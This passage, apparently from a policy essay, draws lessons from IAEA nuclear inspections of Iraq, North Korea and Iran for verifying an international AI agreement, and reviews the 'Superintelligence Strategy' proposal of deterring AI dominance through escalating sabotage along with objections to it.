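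In the 1980s, Iraq passed routine inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency while running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at the same site the inspectors visited, because they were checking what Iraq had declared. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, which they used to dismantle it. The agency then developed a stronger, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. In March 2003 it reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and later found that the inspectors had been right.

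Inspectors caught North Korea's violation early. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. When North Korea refused a special inspection, the board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. The Council only urged it to comply, partly because China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for eight years and then collapsed. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea had expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

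Iran is a mixed case. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, the board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and years of sanctions helped produce a deal in 2015. Iran limited its enrichment and accepted intrusive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites nine days later.

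The inspectors' technical work was often good, and the failures came mostly from limits on their access and from how governments handled their findings. MIRI's draft includes inspections of suspected secret sites to address the access problem. Government handling of findings would be a bigger problem for AI, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and both hold a veto in the Security Council. Governments would also have less time to respond. North Korea took 13 years to get from the first referral to its first nuclear test, while a developer can train a model in months and copy it in minutes.

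### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes enforcement without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta. They argue that a country close to controlling superintelligence would threaten every rival's survival, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to attempt such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

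*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. They would begin with spying, then covertly corrupt a training run or damage the chips. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply and finally bomb the data centres. The paper recommends that governments announce these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and that they build large data centres away from cities.

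The main objection is that nobody knows when to strike. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that deterrence needs clear red lines and a reliable way to see a rival approaching them. An AI project might cross a red line through better software on computers it already has, which is harder to recognise than a missile launch. OpenAI's leaders misunderstood warnings from their own staff this year, so a foreign spy could easily miss a danger or see one that wasn't there.

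Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work with imprecise red lines, because a government that might be attacked has reason to stay well short of them. The original paper adds that rivals could reduce mistakes by allowing some inspection of each other's projects. Relying on inspections makes sabotage less of an alternative to a treaty than it first appears, and an actual attack can destroy the trust that inspections need. Before the 2025 strikes on Iran, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.
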